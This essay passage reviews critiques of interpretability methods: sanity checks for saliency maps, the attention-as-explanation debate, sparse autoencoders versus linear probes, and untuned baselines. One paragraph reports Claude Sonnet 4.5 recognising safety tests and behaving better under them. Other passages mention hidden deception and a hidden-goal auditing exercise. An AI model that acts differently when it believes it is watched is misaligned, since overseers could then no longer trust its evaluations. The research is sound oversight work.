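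The numerical measures also disagreed with each other. On Inception v3, a structural similarity index scored Grad-CAM's maps before and after scrambling as very alike, so the index grouped Grad-CAM with the two failing methods. Grad-CAM's pass is therefore less clear than it looks in the table.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no training data or model, yet its output looked strikingly like the maps from Guided BackProp and its variants. The researchers used a one-layer network to explain the resemblance. In a flat area of a picture, every small neighborhood activates the same units, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The edges therefore show up even if the weights are random. Since edges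 usually outline the object, a viewer who expects the network to respond to a bird sees the bird in the map and takes this as confirmation.

The tests had limits, and Adebayo and colleagues declined to call their results a verdict on existing methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided BackProp highlighted the object that determined the label, and its map differed visibly from that of a random network, so it passed the test. Ordinary photographs with one subject may give any method little chance to show a difference. Guided BackProp does respond to the model in some settings, but a user with a single ordinary picture can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

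### Attention weights

Researchers who worked on text already had a similar picture in their models' attention weights. Many of these models turned each word into a list of numbers, gave each word a weight so that the weights added up to 1, and passed only the weighted average of the lists to the last part of the model. If "waste" had a weight of 0.6 in a film review, it seemed natural to say that the model had classified the review as negative mainly because of that word. The name "attention" probably made this reading seem even more natural.

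Claims that attention weights explain a model's predictions were common, but Jain and Wallace (2019) knew of no formal tests of them when they wrote *Attention is not Explanation*. They admitted that one of the two had made such a claim. They ran three experiments on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient and the change in output when they deleted the word. They used a correlation that is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. For recurrent models, which read a text in sequence, the average correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. For a simpler model that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was lower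 for recurrent models because a recurrent model's list of numbers for a word also contains information from the surrounding words, so a weight on that list isn't a weight on the word alone.

They then shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded how much the output changed. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The output also hardly changed for many other texts, including some where a single word had held most of the weight.

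Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They found such weights for many texts. In the film review, the search shifted the weight from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed the same. A heatmap highlighting "was" looks absurd, but it accounts for the prediction equally well. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis. When a note did mention diabetes, moving the weights changed the output.

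Jain and Wallace acknowledged several weaknesses in their study. The gradient and deletion measures they compared with attention weights aren't ground truth about a model either, and how strongly those measures should correlate with attention is a matter of opinion. The model might also almost never produce the substitute weights they tested.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, built on that last weakness. They found the correlation results convincing but rejected the shuffling and the search. The component that produces attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, so replacing the weights with other numbers breaks the connection that made them interesting. Choosing new weights separately for every text also gives the search enormous freedom. The average film review in the data had 179 words, and many different sets of 179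 weights can be expected to produce the same single score.

Their own experiments had more varied results. A model that sorted news articles into business and world news scored 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 when they fixed all the weights to be equal. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. They dropped that dataset and a similar one because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight copies of the same model from different random starting points. For some hospital notes, the weights varied a great deal between these copies, which made large differences in Jain and Wallace's results there less surprising.

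Wiegreffe and Pinter next asked whether another model could use the information in the weights. They trained a simple model that processed each word separately and then took a weighted average. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with fixed equal weights, 0.888 when it learned its own weights, and 0.905 with fixed weights taken from the recurrent model.

To make a fairer adversary, they trained a complete second model to minimize, for each text,

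(difference between the two models' outputs) − λ × (difference between their attention weights)

where λ sets how hard the second model pushes its weights away from the original's. This model has to learn one way of assigning weights that works for every text. On film reviews it succeeded, with a score of 0.906 against 0.902 for the original. Its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the adversary's weights to the simple word-by-word model, its score fell to 0.700, well below what it got with equal weights. In a set of notes about anemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones.

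The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Quite different weights can accompany the same prediction, even in a properly trained model, so an attention heatmap doesn't establish why the model gave its answer. But trained weights are not arbitrary. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar position the same year. They altered the weights of trained text classifiers and found that attention is a noisy predictor of a word's importance and not a fail-safe indicator.

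The remaining disagreement was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers ask only for a plausible one, which makes sense to people in the way that their reasons for their own past actions do. An output can have many plausible explanations, so finding another doesn't refute the first. The quality of a plausible explanation depends on how people respond to it, which neither paper tested. Researchers who colored words and called them the reason for a prediction were claiming faithfulness, and both papers advise caution about that claim.

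The exchange was close to ideal as open criticism. Jain and Wallace released code good enough for their critics to reproduce their results quickly. After the critics' first blog post, they revised their paper and thanked the critics in the revised version.

### Methods, tests and effort afterwards

Some researchers responded by trying to make attention weights more faithful explanations. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposals to make the weights sparser, guide them during training and account for the size of the vectors they multiply. It also cites researchers who questioned the need for faithful attention when saliency methods already existed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) is another attempt at repair. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (late 2025) still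 offers attention weights as explanations for which law applies to a case. It cites both sides of the debate and agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but it also deletes the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes, where a 2016 paper might have shown only the highlighted text.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on how explanation methods are tested. It examines 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences. One third supported the method only with examples that looked reasonable, and 58 percent used some quantitative test. Over the period, the share relying on examples alone fell and the share with quantitative tests rose slightly.

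Few papers ran the tests that the critics recommended. In a slightly larger set of 361 papers, Nauta and colleagues list five that scrambled the weights and three that shuffled the labels. Another 31 removed or added parts of the input in the order the explanation ranked them, and 62 compared the explanation with what people expected it to show. The scrambling tests had existed for only about two years when the survey period ended, and the survey's search would have missed papers whose titles mentioned "saliency" but not "explanation" or "interpretation". Even so, a map scores well on the most common of these tests if it matches human expectations, and an edge detector can do that.

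The preference has lasted. *Soft-CAM* (2025) introduces a new method for medical images and compares it with older ones by measuring how well the highlighted patches overlap with areas clinicians marked. In one comparison, Guided BackProp scores higher than the new method, although it had failed the scrambling tests seven years earlier. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) observes more generally that methods which fail the scrambling tests do very well on other metrics.

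Other researchers did take up the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to models that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to its own method. Researchers have also compared trained and random networks to check sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that rewrites a model's internal activations as combinations of a few directions. Researchers corrected the deletion tests, too. Covering pixels with a fixed color can confound the result, so they developed replacements that look more like ordinary pictures, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts.

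The critiques did not reduce the amount of work on explanation, and any effect on it is hard to detect. Nauta and colleagues counted more papers on the subject almost every year, with especially large jumps at NeurIPS in 2018 and 2020. The number of papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without proposing a new one also rose substantially in 2019 and 2020, which is probably the most encouraging sign in their data. The critiques changed how researchers evaluated methods more than they changed the methods themselves.

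### What doctors get from a heatmap

Medical imaging is a hard test of the critiques' influence because many researchers in the field apply methods that others developed. Of the 127 studies covered by *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 describe an explanation method, and 31 of those use Grad-CAM. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* calls Grad-CAM the de facto standard for medical images.

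Grad-CAM passed the weight test in 2018, so its popularity might even count as a success for the critics. Nauta and colleagues stress, however, that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview, cites a study of chest X-rays in which common methods like Grad-CAM often fell short on reproducibility or on sensitivity to the weights. It also concludes that saliency maps have practical value in medicine. Guided BackProp remains in use too, and *A pipeline for developing deep learning prognostic prediction models* lists it among the most used techniques for images of the heart and blood vessels. The paper describes it as highlighting the pixels with the highest impact on the output, which the scrambling tests had put in doubt.

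Testing of heatmaps is also uneven. *Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) checks its Grad-CAM maps of tissue samples by deleting and inserting the highlighted regions. *StoneXAI-Net*, on kidney stones, cites a review that found heatmaps are often presented without such checks, and says the field demonstrates explanations without assessing them. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the recommended way to hide image regions from a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, is not yet common in medical imaging.

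The continued use of Guided BackProp doesn't look much like a fragile cascade by the rough test of Bikhchandani and colleagues, because years of contrary evidence have barely reduced its use. Something more practical is probably keeping it in use, such as ready-made software, reviewers who expect a heatmap, or clinicians who like one.

The best argument for heatmaps is that clinicians may be right to like them, since a map that draws a radiologist's eye to a suspicious area can be useful even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. *xAI-CV* describes a study of collapsed lungs in which attention-based maps reproduced the abnormal areas better than Grad-CAM did, and physicians rated them higher. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites evidence that clinicians can view explanations positively, although usability depends on matters such as clarity and color,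 and clinicians risk deferring to the machine.

This argument needs evidence from users, and there isn't much. Only 22 percent of the method papers in Nauta and colleagues' survey included a user study, and about 5 percent included one with experts in the relevant field. The share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent throughout the period, so defenders of plausible explanations had not been testing them on users more often.

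The argument also covers only some uses. Suppose a model detects pneumonia partly by recognizing a marker that one hospital places in the corner of its X-rays. A radiologist could spot the problem from a faithful map, which would highlight the marker. If the map were merely plausible, it would highlight the lungs, and she would be falsely reassured and worse off than with no map. The paper on pediatric pneumonia uses Grad-CAM to validate the behavior of its final model, which is a use the argument doesn't cover.

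## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

Criticism of heatmaps changed how researchers tested explanations but had little visible effect on how many people worked on heatmaps. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the next popular tool in interpretability, followed a different course after Anthropic set off the excitement about them in October 2023. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had spent much of 2024 on SAEs published evidence against them and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them. People disagreed less about individual results than about how useful SAEs would become, so the episode tests fairly directly whether open research can correct mistaken expectations of a method.

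### Superposition and how an SAE works

A language model represents each word of a text as a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in every layer. The model would be easier to explain if each number stood for one concept, but a single number often responds to several unrelated ones. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept has its own direction in the space of possible activations, and the activations are a weighted sum of these directions:

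*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *f* is the direction of one concept (a "true feature"), and each *a* measures how strongly that concept is present. There are many more directions than activations, but nearly all the *a*'s are zero for any given word.

Superposition works only if few concepts are present at once. Suppose a model uses two numbers to represent three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, measuring the activations along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. Ignoring the negative values gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 2, the measurements are 1, 1 and −2, so both concepts look half as strong as they are.

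An SAE tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its two steps, which in simplified notation are:

*z* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

The first step turns the activations into a much longer list *z*, whose entries are called latents. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The second step adds up the directions of the latents that remain active, which are the columns of *D*, to rebuild an approximation of the original activations. In one of their experiments, the model had 2,304 activations and the SAE had 73,728 latents. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimize the average of

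‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many latents, and λ sets its strength.

SAEs are trained without a list of concepts to find. Afterwards, researchers collect the texts that activate each latent most and usually ask another language model to describe what they have in common. Early papers found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers hope that the SAE's directions match the true features, but the training objective doesn't require this. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions often occur together, each with strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each has a penalty of 2λ when both are present. An SAE with one latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activations just as well, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The penalty can therefore favor a latent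 for the combination over latents for the two concepts.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers couldn't directly check whether an SAE had found them. Instead, they measured how well it rebuilt the activations and how few active latents it needed. The usual reconstruction score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Researchers counted a new design as progress if it scored higher with the same number of active latents. This made it easy to show improvement over the last SAE without showing that SAEs were useful.

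### The rise

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders to work published in 2011. In 2023 two teams, one of them at Anthropic, used them to look for concepts inside language models. Anthropic's paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, appeared that October and studied a small one-layer model. In May 2024 the company reported interpretable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It also briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had amplified the latent for the bridge.

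*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by the researcher agarriga, attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to the charisma of Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and to the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. If that's right, it fits Bikhchandani and colleagues' expectation that a theory's adoption depends on the reputation of its early supporters. Researchers also had good reasons to work on SAEs. The results on Claude 3 Sonnet showed that the method could work on a large model, and Google DeepMind soon released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its openly available Gemma 2 models, so other groups didn't have to pay to train their own.

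Many new designs followed. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents, BatchTopK applies that limit to a batch of words rather than to each word, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in a hierarchy. Other changes were repairs, such as "ghost grads", which keep latents from becoming permanently inactive during training.

Some people also hoped SAEs would be the first step toward "enumerative safety", a plan to list everything a model represents. The list would have to be accurate enough to rule out hidden dangers such as deception. The value of the whole line of work depended on how close SAEs could come to being complete and correct, which reconstruction scores barely measured.

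### Doubts from the first day

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, assigned probabilities to ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. He scored them in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day the paper appeared and judged that it had done three of the ten things. His score, which equals the actual number of successes minus the number he expected, was −0.74. He had therefore expected 3.74 successes, so the paper fell only a little short of his already low expectations.

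Casper complained that Anthropic relied on hand-picked examples and didn't compare SAEs with ordinary ways of finding and changing a model's behavior. He noted that the company didn't submit its work to peer review, and wondered whether the research served safety or publicity. But he did not think SAE research was misguided, and he cited a study by Marks and colleagues that used SAEs on a practical task.

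His readers disagreed in the comments. One replied that it was important to know whether the method worked on large models, and that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. Another looked through the examples for a latent about dangerous AI and found closely related text among the passages that barely activated it, so an alarm built on that latent would probably miss real cases. Others discussed a letter to the UK Parliament in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding models. They mostly blamed the firm, since Anthropic's researchers had said that much remained to be done.

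These objections were public in May 2024 and didn't slow the work much. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope that August, and BatchTopK appeared in December.

### A test against linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of SAEs that did not depend on knowing the true features. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, SAEs should help with some task that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

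The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted on labeled examples. The team expected it to do better on prompts like those it was trained on, because it learns from the labels directly. But it has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE latents should have to rely on the main concepts, so it might do better on unfamiliar prompts.

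The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into obeying a harmful request, to some of the harmful prompts. It also made harmless prompts from alarming text, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The second test set used other datasets, new jailbreaks and new ways of putting alarming text in harmless prompts. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples in the second test set. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

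The linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, contrary to the team's prediction.

The SAEs had been trained on ordinary text and might have missed concepts that matter in conversations, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations and found that these had lost information that mattered for the task. The probe scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower after the SAE's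 extra training.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team cleaned the data, which helped the linear probe too, so the comparison probably understates what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in datasets more easily, by looking at the texts that most activated a linear probe.

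A reader objected that the test was unfair because an SAE's latents contain strictly less information than the activations, and the linear probe was trained on the exact concept being tested. The reader also argued that the model might represent harm slightly differently from the labels, in which case an SAE that correctly found the model's version would still do worse than the probe. The objection is reasonable, and Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should win. But detecting harmful prompts requires the concept in the labels, which a linear probe found easily.

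The team called its own result disheartening but did not think it was enough reason to change course. It gave more weight to the combined results of several groups. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) had compared the two kinds of probe on many varied datasets and found that SAE probes rarely did better, mainly when many of the labels were wrong and perhaps when there was little data. Others had found poor results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deception. Anthropic researchers, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority and speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs".

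### AxBench and the reply to it

The evidence on steering came from outside the companies. Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes so that it brings in a chosen concept, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford University, compared SAEs with a range of other methods for steering and for detecting concepts in text. Google had made this possible by releasing the Gemma 2 models and the SAEs.

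AxBench took 500 concept descriptions for each of four layers in two models, all from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. The supervised methods trained on 144 labeled examples per concept, produced with help from another language model. A judge model rated each steered response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for addressing the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

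For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which trains the model further. SAEs were "not competitive" on steering or detection. On both, they did worse than an older, simpler method that takes the average activations of texts containing the concept and subtracts the average activations of texts without it. Wu and colleagues had some interest in the outcome because they also introduced their own method, which did well, but the simpler method's success doesn't depend on theirs.

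The concepts came from SAE labels, which favors SAEs only if the labels are right. A latent labeled "baseball" that actually responds to team names will steer badly toward baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, followed up on that possibility in May 2026. They matched latents to the tags that people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and measured how well each latent detected each tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with little influence on the model's output, kept the best 50 pairs, and chose the steering strength separately for each pair.

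SAEs labeled this way came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, and did much better than in *AxBench*. They still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal and point out that prompting has an advantage because developers trained the model to follow instructions. That matters for understanding the model's internals, but much less to someone who only wants a response about baseball.

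Their result makes it likely that bad labels hid some of what SAEs could do. But it covers only latents selected for a good match, so it doesn't measure how often an SAE will have a good latent for the concept a user needs. The method also requires labeled data, and the main attraction of SAEs had been that they didn't need any.

### Almost as good with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues questioned the scores that had made SAEs look successful. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on them. When every direction was equally common, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations with an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent. They then made some directions much more common than others, as in real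 models. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but they found the common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. TopK recovered 43 percent of all the directions, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent.

That is bad news for enumerative safety, since a rare concept may be dangerous. The artificial data left out the correlations between concepts that real activations have, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding them would only make the problem harder.

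They also trained SAEs on real activations with part of each SAE held at or near random values, much as the 2018 tests of heatmaps had scrambled a classifier's weights. One version froze the latents' directions, another let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start, and a third froze the encoder, which determines which texts activate each latent. If the usual scores measured what an SAE had learned, these SAEs should have scored much worse than fully trained ones.

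| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: how well a model can predict from a latent's description which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The close match comes largely from the version that let directions move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, and after such a turn its learned part is three quarters as large as its random part, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Full training does add something, and the experiments can't show that SAEs learn nothing.

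They do show that the standard scores are easy to reach for other reasons. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Smith and colleagues had described another weakness the year before. If 98,000 of an SAE's 100,000 latents each recognized one particular pair of words, and the other 2,000 were uninterpretable but did all the reconstruction of the activations, an average over latents would rate the SAE 98 percent interpretable. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and they propose the random versions as a minimum test for new designs.

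### Who lowered the estimate

The fullest account of the mistake is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), in which the interpretability team admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its own work on SAEs. The team had tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity without knowing what a better score meant. It felt it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable version of any activation, and believed it would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on tasks.

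The account also discusses an experiment by Anthropic, which had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer misbehaved in its safety tests because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind writes that during its SAE work it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

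The DeepMind team's claim of over-investment in SAEs is more credible because the team had built Gemma Scope and had ample reason to defend it. The claim is still an informed guess, because nobody on the team measured how much effort SAEs deserved. Smith and colleagues themselves wrote that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from one that later designs will fix. Researchers once gave up on adversarial training partly because of bad early versions, and the same could happen with SAEs.

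Outsiders supplied much of the evidence against SAEs but apparently didn't change many minds by themselves. Casper's criticism had been public for ten months, and *AxBench* for about two, when the DeepMind team published its test. According to agarriga, the turning point seems to have been the DeepMind team's announcement that it was disappointed and would stop. If so, researchers followed respected insiders in abandoning SAEs, as some had in adopting them. The excitement would then look like the fragile herding in Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, which a little new information can reverse, although the evidence against SAEs was more than slight and had accumulated from several groups.

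The correction took about 17 months from Anthropic's first paper, while conferences kept accepting weak defenses against adversarial images for a decade. It could have come sooner, since linear probes and prompting were both available in 2023. One reader of the DeepMind post recalled finding that year, in a research training program, that subtracting the average of one group of activations from that of another worked very well for both steering and classification. The results appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, where few people would have seen them. The group never compared its method with SAEs, which other researchers in the same program were starting to develop.

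The DeepMind team published its own negative results as informal notes on a forum because it didn't think they would make a good paper. The forum's moderators promoted the post partly because it reported negative results. Public models and informal publication both helped here, and neither requires a conference to accept a paper about something that failed.

### What SAEs are still good for

Sam Marks, whose study Casper had cited, replied that people who had hoped for an exhaustive list of a model's concepts should change their minds a good deal, though he had never expected one himself. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He had treated SAEs as clustering that is loosely connected to how the model works.

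Marks thinks most of the value lies in problems where researchers can't collect data that isolates the behavior they want to remove. In his example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies has learned to rely on gender. A researcher with an SAE can find the latents for gender and switch them off, even without examples that separate gender from profession. He conceded that deleting certain words also works well on this task, which makes it weaker evidence. Another researcher replied that anyone who put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability would probably not face the problem.

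The Google DeepMind team agrees that SAEs are useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. It says SAEs and related methods have revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that models can plan ahead. SAEs also helped in an exercise in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it. The exercise was easier than a real investigation because the searchers had the training data, and some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The team thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it.

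Work on SAEs continued, and Google DeepMind announced a second Gemma Scope on 22 December 2025, three weeks after its account of its errors. Work from 2026 includes the Danish rebuttal, the random baselines and a new benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data. Much of this work examines what SAEs can and can't do, as Smith and colleagues had recommended, instead of trying to raise reconstruction scores.

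### Whether the turn to practical tasks is another herd

Besides leaving SAEs, Google DeepMind gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and called on others to join it. It proposed that interpretability researchers test their progress on tasks related to the safety of advanced AI. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first and limiting exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that can confirm the findings.

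Critics worry that this could lead the field to converge prematurely again. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a May 2026 post by the blogger yogesh, argues that interpretability can succeed by understanding a model or by improving a measurable result, and that pursuing the second tends to displace the first. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, yet the new approach compares researchers who do it with people who simply prompt the model. The post therefore expects the surviving projects to be those that outperform prompting, whether or not they explain anything. Its example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, also from May 2026, which train a model to describe activations in words. Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions could include things the activations don't contain.

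A commenter on the DeepMind post objected more broadly that open-ended curiosity drives many important discoveries, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what practical use their theories would have. Another researcher answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical steps. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and thinks some of the field should do it, but argues that researchers do too much of it because they enjoy it.

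The DeepMind team's change of course wasn't herding, because the team was responding to its own experiments and those of several other groups, which supported the same conclusion. A student who drops SAEs because the team did, without looking at the evidence, would be herding, and some of that may be happening. agarriga describes people who say that SAEs don't work and imply that he should study something else. He thinks they are overreacting, although SAEs never helped him in his research. He estimates that SAEs explain only about 80 percent of the variance in activations, but many of their latents are interpretable, and he believes that better engineering could improve them a great deal.

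Nobody in this argument has a reliable count of who is working on what. Google DeepMind says it is "pretty hard to tell" whether complete reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Its impression that most people in the field favor curiosity-driven research is a large part of its case for asking them to move to other work.

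## Reported gains that vanished under equal tuning

SAE researchers counted a new design as progress when it beat the previous SAE, and few checked it against a linear probe. Researchers in several other areas of machine learning were also careless about their baselines, the older or simpler methods they compared new ones with. They often tuned the new method carefully and the baseline hardly at all. Between 2017 and 2020, several teams reran such comparisons on equal terms, and most of the reported gains shrank or disappeared.

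### How a method can win without being better

Before training a model, a researcher chooses its hyperparameters, which are settings such as how fast the model learns. Researchers usually tune these settings by training the model many times with different values and keeping the ones that work best. Tuning takes a lot of computing time, and researchers have more reason to spend it on their own method than on a rival's.

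As an invented example, suppose two methods are equally good. With either one, the accuracy of a random setting follows a bell curve with a mean of 70 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher tries 5 settings of the old method and 100 of the new one, and reports the best result for each. On average, the reported accuracy is 72.3 percent for the old method and 75.0 percent for the new one. The new method scores higher 95 percent of the time, because 100 of the 105 settings tried were for that method.

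If ten more groups each invent a method no better than these two and try 100 settings of it, roughly half will beat 75.0 and publish, and the rest will drop the idea. The best of the ten will score about 76.5. After a hundred groups, the record will be about 77.7. A chart of published results would show a steady rise of more than five points, although no method is better than any other.

Anyone who downloads the code can reproduce every number on that chart, but the old method would also have reached 77.7 if someone had tried 10,000 settings of it. Equal tuning alone would not keep false gains out of the literature. A new method that is exactly as good as the old one will still score higher half the time by chance, and if only those results are published, every paper reports a gain.

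### Neural recommenders

A recommender system predicts what people will want to buy, watch or read from their own and others' past choices. Neural networks quickly came to dominate research on these systems. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a neural method for producing ranked lists of recommendations.

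They first tried to reproduce the published results. If the code or data wasn't public, they wrote to all the paper's authors and waited 30 days. They reproduced only 7 of the 18. Researchers were sharing the code for their own methods more often than in the past, but in many cases they still left out the code for tuning, evaluation and the baselines, which outsiders need to judge whether a comparison was fair.

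Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then compared the seven methods with simple ones, trying 35 settings of each simple method. One simple method recommends items similar to those a person already chose, counting two items as similar if the same people chose both. Another takes a random walk from a person to an item they chose, then to someone else who chose it, then to another item that second person chose. The simplest recommends the most popular items to everybody. They also compared two of the neural methods with SLIM, a linear method from 2011.

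| Neural method | Dataset and score | Neural method's result | Best simple or linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN (2018) | CiteULike-a, hit rate in top 5 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| MCRec (2018) | MovieLens 100K, precision in top 10 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| CVAE (2017) | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.077 | 0.184 |
| CDL (2015) | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.054 | 0.214 |
| NeuMF (2017) | MovieLens 1M, hit rate in top 10 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
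| SpectralCF (2018) | MovieLens 1M, recall in top 20 | 0.184 | 0.291 |
| Mult-VAE (2018) | Netflix, recall in top 20 | 0.263 | 0.255 |

Six of the seven methods often lost to the simple ones. Only Mult-VAE consistently beat all the simple methods, by 10 to 20 percent, but it beat SLIM by at most 5 percent, and that advantage depended on which score was used. On another dataset, CMN beat the personalized simple methods but lost by a wide margin to a list of the most popular items.

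CVAE always beat its predecessor, CDL, so the reported improvement was real. But a simple method that also used the items' descriptions found more than twice as many relevant items in a list of 50 as either of them. The problem spread further with NeuMF, which several later papers used as their state-of-the-art baseline even though a method could beat it and still do worse than SLIM.

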